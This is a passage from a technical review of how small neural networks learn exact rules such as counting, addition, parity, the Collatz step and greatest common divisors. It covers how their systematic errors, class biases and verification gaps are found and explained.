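| Double histogram | how many distinct values occur as often as this one | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Frequency ranking | the distinct values, most frequent first | 82.89% | 16.45% |
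| Addition | the digits of the sum | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Addition with hints | the same, with letters that mark digit positions | 91.52% | 39.66% |

Addition has the widest gap between token accuracy, at 75.12%, and the share of answers that are entirely correct, at 2.73%. With two two-digit numbers, the scoring covers five output positions, including filler after the sum. If errors were independent, about 24% of these answers would be entirely correct. The actual share is lower because the errors were spread across nearly all the answers.

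### A program that counts seven and answers six

The histogram program should replace each value in its input with the number of times that value occurs, so 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. It had a perfect score on its sampled test, but when the input was seven copies of 4, it answered 6 at every position instead of 7.

The code shows that the counting was correct. For a 4, an attention head selects every position that holds a 4 and adds one for each, which gives seven. But the classifier can output only the labels in its training data, which run from 1 to 6. The program therefore could not output 7, which is an extreme form of class bias.

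The gap in the training data is unsurprising, because only six of the 6⁷ = 279,936 possible seven-symbol strings, or one in 46,656, repeat a single symbol throughout. A random training set of about 20,000 examples will usually contain none of them, and neither will a random test set drawn the same way.

Lee and colleagues also took another model, with the same design but a different random seed, and tested it on all 335,922 inputs in the domain. It failed on 42, or about one in 8,000. A random test of 2,000 inputs would have a 78% chance of missing all of these failures. They were all six inputs in which a value appeared seven times and 36 of the 216 in which a value appeared six times. The missing label explains only the failures on counts of seven, because 6 was already among the labels. The failures on counts of six may have occurred because such examples were rare in training.

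To repair the network, they generated 45% of the training examples with one value filling at least half of the input, often all of it, and retrained the whole network. All five networks trained this way, each with a different seed, answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, so they execute the rule exactly on inputs of up to seven symbols. The result does not extend to eight copies of a symbol, for which the networks have no label.

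Even the repaired program gets from a count of seven to the answer 7 indirectly. When the input is seven copies of 4, the count itself contributes 8.8 to the score for 6 and −7.0 to the score for 7. The program also adds up the counts at all seven positions to get 49, and this total favours 7 strongly enough that 7 wins by 67.8 to 54.4. The margin of 13.4 is comfortable, but it depends on a balance of learned weights that a programmer would not write into a counting program.

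The same approach worked less well for sorting. Five networks with ordinary training failed on between 4 and 20 of the 19,530 possible inputs. Given six 3s, one network returned a 1 followed by five 3s. Adding more examples with repeated values to the training data fixed the failures on inputs with six identical values but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48, apparently because the repeats displaced other useful examples. A later training mixture produced one network with no failures, but another network trained on the same mixture had 68. The success came after about 30 exploratory runs, so it shows that training can find an exact sorting program but not that it does so reliably.

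In frequency ranking, the programs made errors even though every label was available. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the baseline program gave 4, 4, 1. It had correctly counted four 4s. Without this count, the correct answer for the second position, 3, would have scored 15.9 and 4 would have scored 15.8. The count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program chose 4. A program trained on more examples with tied counts gave 4, 1, 1 for the same input. Each of these programs has about 2,000 lines of code and 96 learned components. Lee and colleagues could trace single errors through the code but did not recover the full ranking method.

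Larger networks and better-chosen training examples raised sequence accuracy to 76.30% on addition and 84.22% on addition with hints. The selected programs for six of the nine tasks still had known counterexamples. The addition program dropped the carry in 19 + 22 and returned 31, and the reversal program turned 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3 despite its token accuracy of 99.96%.

### What changes when soft choices become discrete

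Converting a network to code can introduce errors. During one addition run, the network with soft choices reached a sequence accuracy of 90.50%, but the Python program made from the same checkpoint got only 14.16% of the sums right. The scoring does not explain the drop, because the program was scored only on the digits of the answer, while the network was also scored on the filler after the sum.

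A soft attention head may read a blend of two variables, and later layers adapt to that blend. When the head is restricted to one variable, those layers receive input they were not trained on. They could adjust during continued training, but the run still ended at 56.12%. On the double histogram task, five networks all scored above 99.89% while their choices were soft. Their final programs scored 32.01%, 77.28%, 92.10%, 96.90% and 100%.

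An exact result for an extracted program therefore applies to that program and not to the soft network it came from. It is even weaker evidence about an ordinary transformer, which never has to make its choices discrete.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A logic solver can check a network without running every input. Lee and colleagues used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. For a given input length, they translated the network's operations and the rule into constraints and used Z3 to search for an input on which the two give different outputs. If Z3 returned one, they ran the Python program on it to confirm the error. If Z3 proved that no such input exists, the network is exact at that length, provided that the constraints describe both the network and the rule correctly. But their constraints for frequency ranking did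 not include the order of tied values, so a program could have passed while breaking ties wrongly.

A solver can rule out many inputs with one deduction, but the deductions may take longer than the runs they replace. For double histogram, the solver Z3 took about 100 minutes to check inputs of total length seven (a start marker and six symbols). At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours, so Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs and found no errors. Exhaustive checking soon becomes infeasible for longer inputs, because each additional symbol multiplies the number of inputs by six.

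Solvers can check a program on inputs of every length if the program is simple enough. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) worked with C-RASP, a small language for programs that count symbols and compare the counts, as some transformers can. For example, a C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets from left to right. It accepts a string if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. The tool Kind 2 tries to prove that a C-RASP program agrees with a reference program on every string, and otherwise returns a string on which they differ.

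Jiang and colleagues fed these counterexamples back into an automatic search for smaller programs. Within five minutes per task, the search found a program that provably matched the reference for 15 of 18 languages (sets of strings that a program should accept). However, these programs came from a search over code, not from a trained network. Checking is also undecidable both for transformers in general and for C-RASP programs, so no method can decide every case. C-RASP cannot express parity, and on that task the search never exceeded 80% accuracy, even on its training examples.

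### Parity at any length

Recurrent networks can learn parity, sometimes in a form that a finite check can cover. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 units on all strings of 0s and 1s up to length 10. Its internal state is a list of 100 numbers, and after each symbol it outputs the parity of the string so far. It remained accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

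To explain this, van Rossem and Saxe described the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed transition from each state for each input symbol. Parity needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged. They recorded the network's internal state after each training string and counted nearly identical states as one. Early in training, almost every string had its own state, as if the network were memorising the answers. Later, many states merged until every transition led to an existing state, and the error then dropped at all lengths at once.

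The proposed mechanism relies on the network's output changing smoothly with its internal state. Suppose two strings require the same outputs whatever symbols follow, and the network already handles one of them correctly. Moving the other string's state towards that one's brings its outputs closer to the correct ones, so gradient descent tends to pull the two states together. The theory predicts that only such pairs merge, and all 103,460 pairs that merged in the experiment were of this kind. It also predicts that merging requires enough training data and small initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on strings of length 100 rose from chance to 100% across a sharp boundary. Networks on both sides had fitted their training data, so their training performance could not be used to tell which had learned the rule.

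The final automaton had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm that removes redundant states reduced it to the two-state machine. This proves that the extracted automaton computes parity at every length. van Rossem and Saxe also give a general guarantee that training on all strings up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs (two here) should be enough. That is too optimistic if the learned automaton is larger, because its extra states could cause errors on longer strings. Two automata with m and n states that disagree anywhere must disagree on some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols, so training strings of length 10 are long enough to rule out errors on longer strings only for learned automata of up to ten states.

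Also, the proof strictly covers only the automaton, because network states counted as identical if they differed by less than 1% of the typical spread. These small differences could in principle build up over a very long string, but tests up to length 10,000 showed no sign of this.

Similar merging occurred on randomly generated tasks with up to seven states. It was less clear in a transformer trained on modular subtraction, where the attention patterns merged but the internal representations did not. A transformer also has no single state that it updates with each symbol, so checking a finite table of transitions cannot establish that its answers are correct at every length.

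## Inputs that go wrong and the structure they share

Even when a domain is too large to test in full, researchers can collect thousands of a network's wrong answers and look for what the inputs that produced them have in common. This is easiest when the mathematics of the rule is well understood, so Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, chose a rule based on the Collatz sequence, which mathematicians have studied for decades.

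### A rule with two loops

In a Collatz sequence, the number after n is n/2 if n is even and (3n + 1)/2 if n is odd. Collatz conjectured in 1937 that every such sequence eventually reaches 1. The networks had a smaller task, which Charton and Narayanan call the long Collatz step. Starting from an odd number, the rule applies (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, and then halves it until it is odd again. If the first loop takes k steps and the second takes k′, the answer is

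κ(n) = ((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′.

For n = 37, the first loop takes one step and gives (3 × 37 + 1)/2 = 56. Three halvings then give 28, 14 and 7, so k = 1, k′ = 3 and the answer is 7.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 small transformers on this rule, each reading and writing numbers in a different base from 2 to 57. Each network trained on about 300 million random odd numbers up to 10^12. On 100,000 test numbers, the share of fully correct answers ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. All the even bases reached at least 81%, while base 33 was the only odd base above 83%.

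The accuracies formed clusters. Networks using eleven odd bases finished near 71% and those using eight others near 56%, and during training the networks jumped from one such level to the next. Grouping the inputs by their last few binary digits explains these levels, whatever base the network uses. If the endings are long enough, a network gets either more than 95% or less than 1% of each group right. Each jump in accuracy came from learning one or more new groups, and the networks learned them in the same order in every base.

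A number's binary ending determines the lengths of both loops. The first loop takes as many steps as there are 1s at the end of the number. The second loop's length can be seen in a number that ends in 01, which has the form 4m + 1. The first loop turns it into 6m + 2, and one halving gives 3m + 1. If m is even, which means the original number ends in 001, then 3m + 1 is odd and the halving stops. If m is odd, the halving continues, and digits further left determine when it stops. Charton and Narayanan proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits always determine both lengths. One odd number in 2^(k+k′) has a given pair of lengths, so classes with long loops are rare. The table lists the first seven classes.

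| k | k′ | Binary ending | Example | Share of odd numbers | Accuracy with this row and all rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 001 | 9 → 7 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 1011 | 11 → 13 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 1101 | 13 → 5 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 00111 | 7 → 13 | 6.25% | 56.25% |
| 1 | 3 | 00101 | 37 → 7 | 6.25% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 2 | 10011 | 19 → 11 | 6.25% | 68.75% |
| 4 | 1 | 101111 | 47 → 121 | 3.1% | 71.9% |

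The base-3 network learned only the first row, the base-11 network the first two, the base-19 network the first four and the base-21 network all seven. Networks with different bases also failed on the same inputs. The base-15 and base-17 networks were both right on 80,997 of the test numbers, both wrong on 16,955, and differed on 2,048. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 3,200.

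The even bases have an advantage because their last digits determine the binary ending. The last digit in base 32 determines the last five binary digits, and in base 24 it determines the last three. In an odd base, the last binary digit depends on all the digits of the number. It is unclear how the odd-base networks sort inputs by binary ending. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers between bases, just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy.

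### Correct arithmetic with the wrong number of steps

Like the inputs that produce them, the wrong answers follow a pattern. The correct answer is always odd, but the base-27 network gave an even answer to 25,082 of the 100,000 test numbers. In about three quarters of its errors, the answer was the correct one multiplied by a power of two. This network had learned to halve up to three times after a first loop of one step, up to twice after two steps, and once after three or four. When an input needed more halvings, the network gave the result of the most halvings it had learned for that loop length.

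The base-19 network had learned at most two halvings after a single first-loop step. By the same pattern, its answer for 37 would be 56/4 = 14 instead of 7. (Nearly all the training numbers had 11 or 12 decimal digits, so 37 stands here for larger numbers that end in 00101.)

If the first loop is longer than any the network has learned, the network usually answers as if it ran the longest loop it has learned and then halved the result once. The base-19 network had learned first loops of up to three steps, but 31 needs five. Three steps take 31 to 107, and halving that gives 53.5. This isn't a whole number, so the network has to output something close to it.

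Similar rounding occurs in even bases, where the last digit of an answer shows whether it is odd. These networks learned to almost always give odd answers, so they could seldom output exactly twice the correct answer, an even number. Of the base-26 network's 10,675 errors, only 328 were exact power-of-two multiples of the correct answer, but another 6,004 were within 0.1% of one. Most of these near misses differed from the exact multiple by 1, 13 or 169, which are powers of 13, half the base.

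Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the networks do the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths. This describes the answers well, if "right" allows for rounding, but it doesn't show that the networks run a loop. The study compared inputs with outputs and did not examine the weights, and a network with a separate formula for each learned pair of k and k′ would make the same mistakes. In either case, as Charton and Narayanan point out, the network has not learned the rule for all inputs.

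Most of the 56 networks were wrong too often for their mistakes to count as residual errors. The base-24 network made only 243 errors on the 100,000 test numbers, and these were also systematic. It got 43% of the inputs with k = 10 right and none with k of 11 or more. Only about one odd number in a thousand has a first loop that long, so the network could fail on all of them and still be 99.7% accurate.

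But 93% of the base-24 network's wrong answers were within 3% of the correct value. On average, they had 9.4 digits, of which the first 2.1 and the last 2.3 were right. In one ten-digit answer, only the sixth and seventh digits were wrong.

Charton and Narayanan tested whether the missed classes were too rare in training by training new networks on data in which every k from 1 to 16 was equally common. Accuracy rose from 99.7% to 100% (rounded) in base 24, but it fell from 99.8% to 93.9% in base 32 and to 0% in nearly all the odd bases. Charton had earlier found that rebalancing the training data greatly improved networks that compute greatest common divisors. For the Collatz rule, however, networks seem to need to learn the frequent short loops first, at least in odd bases.

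Removing the arithmetic did not make the task easier either. Networks that only had to output k and k′ were perfect in bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where the relevant binary digits are visible in the input. But the base-46 network scored 56% on this task, compared with 89% on the full one, and odd-base networks always output k = k′ = 1. Charton and Narayanan suspect that training gets stuck on this output. At least one of its two numbers is right for 75% of inputs, so small changes to the weights bring little improvement.

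### A hidden count

The loop lengths are intermediate quantities that appear in neither the input nor the answer. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, had already found that errors can depend on such a quantity. They studied finite automata like those that van Rossem and Saxe extracted from their recurrent network. An automaton handles one symbol at a time, so an input of length T takes T steps. A transformer has too few layers to devote one to each step. Liu and colleagues call a network a shortcut if it gives the automaton's exact states with far fewer layers than T. They proved that every automaton has a shortcut with a number of layers proportional to log T, and that for many automata a fixed number is enough at any length.

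For parity, a shortcut can count all the 1s at once and then determine whether the count is even. The method is correct, but the second step may be a memorised table that lists "even" or "odd" for each count. A trained network's table will then have gaps at counts that were rare in training.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs was right more than 99% of the time on new sequences from the same distribution. In training, half the symbols were 1s on average, so they then tested parity networks on sequences with more or fewer 1s. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and the errors occurred in sequences with unusual numbers of 1s. The training run contained a million sequences, and 100 random bits have fewer than 26 or more than 74 1s less than once in a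 million sequences.

Recurrent networks made no errors on these sequences, and neither did transformers that wrote down the state after every symbol and had a built-in bias toward recent positions. Both update the parity one symbol at a time, so neither relies on a count that could be unfamiliar.

### Errors without a common input class

The same group later found errors that are much harder to classify. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses the flip-flop, a memory that holds a single bit. The input consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or 1. "Write" stores the next bit, "ignore" means the next bit has no effect, and after "read" the network must output the stored bit. For the input "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0.

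Each training string had 256 instructions (512 symbols), of which 80% were "ignore" on average. On new strings from this distribution, almost every transformer that had finished learning was right on all 26,508 reads. Liu and colleagues then changed only the mix of instructions. Sparse strings had 98% "ignore", so the stored bit was often far back, and dense strings had 10%, so writes and reads were close together. The training distribution can produce all these strings, but some are extremely rare there. A run of 50 "ignore" instructions before a read has a probability of about 1 in 70,000 (0.8^50) in training and about 36% in the sparse test.

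Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers. Without rare strings in the training data, no choice of architecture or training method reliably removed the errors on both tests. Training on a mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings helped most, and 6 of 25 such runs had no detected errors. A small recurrent network made no errors in any of 100 runs, with under 1% of the standard transformer's weights and a twentieth of its training steps.

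The distance to the stored bit explains only some of the failures. Blurred attention, which worsens with the number of positions, would account for errors on sparse strings, but the transformers got most of the sparse reads right and also failed on dense strings, where the bit was only a few symbols back. One standard network made errors at many different distances. Error rates also varied widely between random seeds and even between checkpoints of one training run, whereas the Collatz networks all learned the same classes in the same order.

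Liu and colleagues propose a second cause. To find the latest write, a head must attend more to recent positions than to similar earlier ones, and slightly wrong weights can make it attend to the wrong write. Penalizing spread-out attention during training made errors on the sparse strings much rarer but did not eliminate them. In a simplified version of the task, one network trained with this penalty put nearly all its attention on an early write that a later one had replaced. These errors have definite causes inside the network, even if no simple property of the input predicts them.

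*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) argues that no transformer with softmax attention and a fixed number format can find the latest write in inputs of every length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) adds that such limits depend on how the network rounds and adds numbers. A limit at unbounded length cannot explain errors on 512 symbols, since Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task at that length.

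Experiments with added recurrence support the comparison with recurrent networks. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) tested transformers that process the input in chunks and pass a state from each chunk to the next. Some used chunks of a fixed size, while others used a fixed number of chunks, so their chunks grew with the input. After training on inputs of 512 symbols, the models with fixed-size chunks did better on inputs of 1,024 symbols.

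The 2026 benchmark uses sequences of variable assignments. The flip-flop corresponds to its second level, in which new values overwrite old ones. Transformers trained on 8 to 256 assignments did well on this level at those lengths. On longer sequences, those without position encodings deteriorated immediately, while those with a common rotary encoding deteriorated at about ten times the training length. Recurrent networks stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 also did well on overwriting without special training. They dropped to chance only on harder tasks, such as incrementing or swapping variables, when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens.

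### Sums that are nearly right

Addition networks can also make a different kind of error, where the answer is wrong but close. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with about 10 million weights to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The networks learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units, which is the reverse of the order taught in school. They learned the digits in the same order when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

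Zhao and colleagues explain this by how well a single input digit predicts the answer. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely, so the network can learn this relation immediately. But one number's units digit alone doesn't help predict the sum's units digit, because the other three units digits are random and make every result equally likely. It helps only once the carry is known. For example, if the units column produces no carry and one of its digits is 8, the sum's units digit must be 8 or 9.

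To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. With answers written backwards, the networks then failed to learn the lower digits, which stayed wrong about 90% of the time, as with guessing. The same happened when the thousands digit was correct but did not count towards the loss, so the random labels alone don't explain the failure. The dependence is not absolute, because with answers in normal order and a random hundreds digit, the network still learned the tens and units, although it took about five times as long.

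Zhao and colleagues also subtracted the network's answers from the true sums. At three stages of training, the differences roughly followed a bell curve centered on zero, which was narrower at each later stage. They plotted the differences on a scale from −800 to 800 for the first 1,800 training steps, but needed only −20 to 20 for steps 60,000 to 64,000. They compare the network to an approximation method that gradually improves.

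The bell curve alone is weak evidence for this. Suppose a network gets every digit right except the units digit, which it guesses. Its errors then lie between −9 and 9, with small ones the most common, which already looks roughly like a bell curve. Learning digits from most to least significant would also narrow the curve in stages. By default, the networks also sampled each digit according to its probability instead of choosing the most likely one, which adds some scatter. Choosing the most likely digit left the order of learning unchanged.

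Networks with different position encodings give better evidence. After more than two million training steps, they had learned the thousands, hundreds and tens digits but not the units. Getting the tens right requires the carry from the units column, so the networks must have estimated the size of that column's total without working out its last digit, as a numerical approximation would.

Some errors in the study were not near misses. Networks that sorted four numbers sometimes mixed the digits of two inputs. Given 6589 and 6682, such a network might return 6582 and 6689, as if it had sorted the last digits separately. These mixtures occurred in 6.6% of answers when the second and last digits put the two numbers in opposite orders, and in 3.6% when they gave the same order.

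### Telling a partly learned rule from an approximation

The Collatz and addition networks both improved in steps. At each step, a Collatz network learned to answer a new class of inputs completely while still getting the unlearned classes wrong, whereas an addition network learned one more digit of the answer for every input. Before it learns the units digit, an addition network can be within 9 of every sum but get only about one in ten exactly right.

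The rules themselves may explain much of this contrast. Numbers of similar size have similar sums, so an addition network can get close to the answer with a rough estimate of size. Under the Collatz rule, numbers of similar size can give very different results, such as 7 for 37 but 31 for 41, so a network has to identify the binary ending before it can come close.

The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to its cause. An answer of 14 instead of 7 is off by 100%, yet it is exactly what stopping one halving early produces. The sum from Quirke and colleagues' network suggests a lost carry rather than a rough estimate, because it was off by exactly 100. A faulty step tends to produce answers that are wrong by an exact factor or amount, such as a factor of 2 or a difference of 10 or 100, while an approximation produces a range of small errors on both sides of the correct answer.

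The final digits also show that the base-24 Collatz network's near misses are not simply estimates of size. A rough estimate of a large number can get the first digits right, but it would match the last ones only by luck, and this network got both ends right and the middle wrong. Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern in networks trained to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. Those networks learned the answer from both ends, probably because the first and last digits of a product depend mostly on the nearest digits of the input. The base-24 network's errors could have arisen similarly, if it used the right loop lengths but left the arithmetic in the middle digits unfinished.

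For addition, the most useful test cases are sums where a carry only just occurs or just fails to. Zhao and colleagues tested networks with over 97% ordinary accuracy on sums within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. Accuracy was 98.0% when adding two numbers and 95.3% when adding four. With two numbers, the networks did better on questions where every column produced a carry, at 99.99%. These results are consistent with approximation, since a small error in an estimate near 1,000 can change every digit. They are also consistent with a faulty carry rule, because many of these sums require a carry to pass through several columns. The wrong answers could distinguish the two explanations, which the accuracies alone can't do. If the true sum is 1,000, an approximating network should sometimes answer 999 or 1,001, while one that loses a carry should answer 900 or 990.

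## Class bias and errors that favour some answers

The Collatz networks' errors fell on particular classes of inputs. Errors can also favour particular answers, as in the histogram program that had no label for 7 and answered 6 instead. Such class bias is easy to miss because most rules give some answers much less often than others, and a network can get a rare answer wrong with little loss of accuracy.

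### How to measure class bias

Take the rule that decides whether a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 is a multiple of 500. The correct answer is "yes" for 2,000 numbers and "no" for the other 998,000. Suppose a network makes 1,000 mistakes on the whole domain, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A confusion table, which counts the network's answers separately for each correct answer, might look like this:

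| Correct answer | Network answers "yes" | Network answers "no" | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,100 | 900 | 2,000 | 45% |
| No | 100 | 997,900 | 998,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1,200 | 998,800 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The network misses 45% of the multiples of 500. Its accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always printed "no" would be 99.8% accurate.

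The bottom row shows how often the network gives each answer. It answers "yes" 1,200 times, although "yes" is the correct answer for 2,000 numbers, so its errors favour "no". A high error rate on the rare answer wouldn't be enough to show this. If the network had made 500 errors in each direction, it would still get 25% of the multiples of 500 wrong and only 0.05% of the other numbers, but it would answer "yes" as often as it should.

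A random test set contains few examples of a rare answer. For example, only about 20 of 10,000 random numbers are multiples of 500. Testers can avoid this problem by adding a second test set in which every answer is equally common.

### Networks that find common divisors

*Learning the greatest common divisor* (Charton, 2023) used two such test sets. The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers is the largest whole number that divides both, such as 4 for 8 and 12. Charton trained four-layer transformers on random pairs of numbers up to a million. Most such pairs have a small GCD, because the probability that it equals k is 6/(π²k²), which is 61% for k = 1, 15% for k = 2 and 0.006% for k = 100. One test set consisted of random pairs, and the other contained each GCD from 1 to 100 about equally often.

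The network that read and wrote numbers in base 10 was right on 84.7% of random pairs, but it could find only 13 of the first 100 GCDs. Three rules account for almost all its answers:

1. Pairs with the same GCD get the same answer, with exceptions in about one case in a thousand.
2. The answer is correct only if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base. In base 10, the network had learned the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25.
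3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest learned value that divides it.

The base-10 network thus answered 5 when the GCD was 15, 4 when it was 36, and 1 when it was 7. Every wrong answer under these rules is smaller than the correct one. The rules also imply that the network answers 1 unless both numbers are even or both are multiples of 5. It would therefore answer 1 for 3/4 × 24/25 = 72% of random pairs, although 1 is correct for only 61%.

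The base matters because the last digits of a number show some of its divisors. In base 10, the last digit shows whether 2 or 5 divides a number, and the last two digits show whether 4 or 25 does. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits. In base 2, the network could find shared powers of 2 by counting the zeros at the end. The numbers 8 and 12 are 1000 and 1100 in binary, so they share two final zeros and their greatest common divisor is 2² = 4. But 7 and 14 are 111 and 1110, which share no final zeros, so the network answered 1 instead of 7.

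Bases with several small prime factors therefore worked best. In base 420 (2 × 2 × 3 × 5 × 7), accuracy was 96.8% and the network found 38 of the first 100 GCDs. In base 31, it found only 1 and 31. In base 211, a large prime, it output 1 for almost every pair and still scored 61.3%. Larger networks did no better. In base 30, a network with 300,000 weights reached 93.3% and one with 714 million reached 93.4%.

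The rules can even predict the accuracy. If a base-10 network is right whenever the GCD is a product of 2s and 5s, and wrong otherwise, its accuracy on random pairs is

(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …) = (6/π²) × 4/3 × 25/24 = 84.4%,

which is close to the measured 84.7%. (Charton's appendix gives 88.6%, because its formula combines the two primes incorrectly. In base 15, the product above becomes 71.2% and the measured accuracy was 71.7%, while the appendix gives 80.3%.)

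The base-10 network outputs the smaller divisor because that answer is the most common among pairs it can't tell apart. It has no test for divisibility by 3, so it can't distinguish a pair with GCD 3 from a pair with GCD 1. Among random pairs that share neither a factor of 2 nor a factor of 5, the GCD is 1 in 84% of cases and 3 in 9%, so answering 1 for the whole group is correct most often.

### What changes with the training data

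If this explanation is correct, changing how often each GCD occurs in training should change the errors. Charton tried this in several steps. One step drew the numbers from a log-uniform distribution, in which one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. Both numbers were below 100 in 11% of these training pairs, up from almost none. A further step also made the GCDs log-uniform, with probabilities proportional to 1/k instead of 1/k². The table shows how many of the first 100 GCDs the best network found, with its accuracy on random pairs in brackets.

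| Training pairs | Base 10 | Base 30 | Base 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform numbers | 13 (84.7%) | 27 (94.7%) | 2 (61.3%) |
| Log-uniform numbers | 48 (97.6%) | 56 (98.2%) | 44 (97.2%) |
| Log-uniform numbers and GCDs | 65 (94.3%) | 72 (95.8%) | 64 (94.4%) |

Making large GCDs more common in training helped the networks learn more of them but lowered accuracy on random pairs, most of which have small GCDs. In base 2, accuracy fell to 16.5% because the network failed to learn the GCD 1, a failure Charton attributes to a lack of examples. In bases of 1,000 and above, networks trained this way found 87 to 91 of the first 100 GCDs.

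With log-uniform numbers, the networks also learned primes that don't divide the base, roughly in increasing order, but the pattern of errors stayed the same. In base 1024, for example, the network learned all primes up to 23 but answered 1 for a GCD of 29 and 7 for a GCD of 49. Charton compares this to a sieve, which sorts numbers by one prime after another. Euclid's algorithm, the standard method, works quite differently, by repeated division with remainder.

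In the most informative experiment, Charton made every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training. The base-10 network still gave one answer to all pairs without a common factor of 2 or 5, but that answer changed almost every time he tested it. It was 1 at epoch 266 (each epoch is 300,000 examples), a mixture of 11 and 19 at epoch 267, 73 at epoch 268 and 7 at epoch 269. Accuracy on random pairs dropped from 81% to 6% and then 4%, while the number of GCDs the network found stayed at about 14. The network had kept its groups, but no answer within a group was now more common in the training data than the others. This is strong evidence that label frequency had caused the earlier preference for small answers.

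In base 1000, a network trained on equal frequencies of each GCD eventually got 95 out of 100 GCDs correct. It did worst on the smallest ones, with 43% of answers right for a GCD of 1, 74% for 2 and 85% for 3. On random pairs of numbers, it would be right at most about 60% of the time, which is no better than always answering 1.

Charton and Kempe (2024) later found, in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, that for a fixed number of training steps, networks trained repeatedly on a smaller set of examples did better than networks trained on each example only once. This held for GCDs, modular multiplication and a problem from linear algebra. Repeating a small random subset more often than the rest also sped up learning. Rebalancing brought no comparable gain for the Collatz rule. A network learning that rule has less opportunity to favour one answer, since Charton and Narayanan counted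 23.5 million different answers for the first 50 million odd numbers.

### Preferences, thresholds and starting weights

Unequal label frequency isn't the only possible cause of class bias. To compare the causes, it helps to split each answer's score into the evidence e, which depends on the input, and a preference b, which is the same for every input. The correct answer c then beats a wrong answer w if

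e(c) − e(w) > b(w) − b(c).

A preference for w therefore causes errors only where the evidence for c is weak. Real networks may not separate the two parts so neatly, but an experimenter can measure the preference with inputs that provide no evidence.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) studied shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. They gave three small language models random strings of letters and looked at the probabilities the models assigned to the 26 possible shifts. A random string fits every shift equally well, yet all three models favoured some shifts. One version of Google's Gemma 3 concentrated its probability on a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher always uses a shift of 3. Such a preference can be reasonable, since people use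 some shifts more than others. It becomes a mistake if it outweighs clear evidence, but the experiment did not test whether this happens.

A preference for one answer can also arise after the computation, when a device reads the result. Suderman and Rubino (2026), in *Interpretable rule-based learning in an autonomous thermodynamic network*, simulated a classifier whose logic gates run on heat. Each gate's result is represented by the temperature of a small heat reservoir, cold for True and hot for False. A probe touches the reservoir for a limited time, and the device reads False if the probe becomes excited and True otherwise. Heat makes excitation more likely, but the chance at any moment never exceeds one half, so the device sometimes reads a False as True.

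As a result, the gates wrongly output True far more often than they wrongly output False. When False is correct, the NOT gate outputs True 2.2% of the time, the AND gate 2.6% and the OR gate 7.3%. For each gate, the opposite error occurs less than once in seven million readings. (Read literally, the labels in Suderman and Rubino's table reverse these directions, but only the direction in their text fits the mechanism.) Observing for longer would catch more excitations but also produce more false alarms.

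Suderman and Rubino reduced the bias by running several copies of each gate and reading False if any probe became excited. If one copy misses a False with probability p, N copies all miss it with probability p^N. Using three copies of the OR gate lowers its error rate from 7.3% to 0.04%. When classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, accuracy rose from 48.1% with single gates to 93.7% with three copies, compared with 94.0% for a conventional version. Copying works because each gate fails at random, whereas identical copies of an ordinary trained network would all make the same mistake.

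An ordinary network with two answers can have a similar fault if its cutoff is in the wrong place. The parity network that answered "even" whenever its output rounded to exactly 1/2 is an extreme case. One can test for this fault by moving the cutoff to see whether any position removes all the errors. No position would do so for the network that detects multiples of 500, because it makes errors in both directions, which means some multiples of 500 must score lower than some non-multiples.

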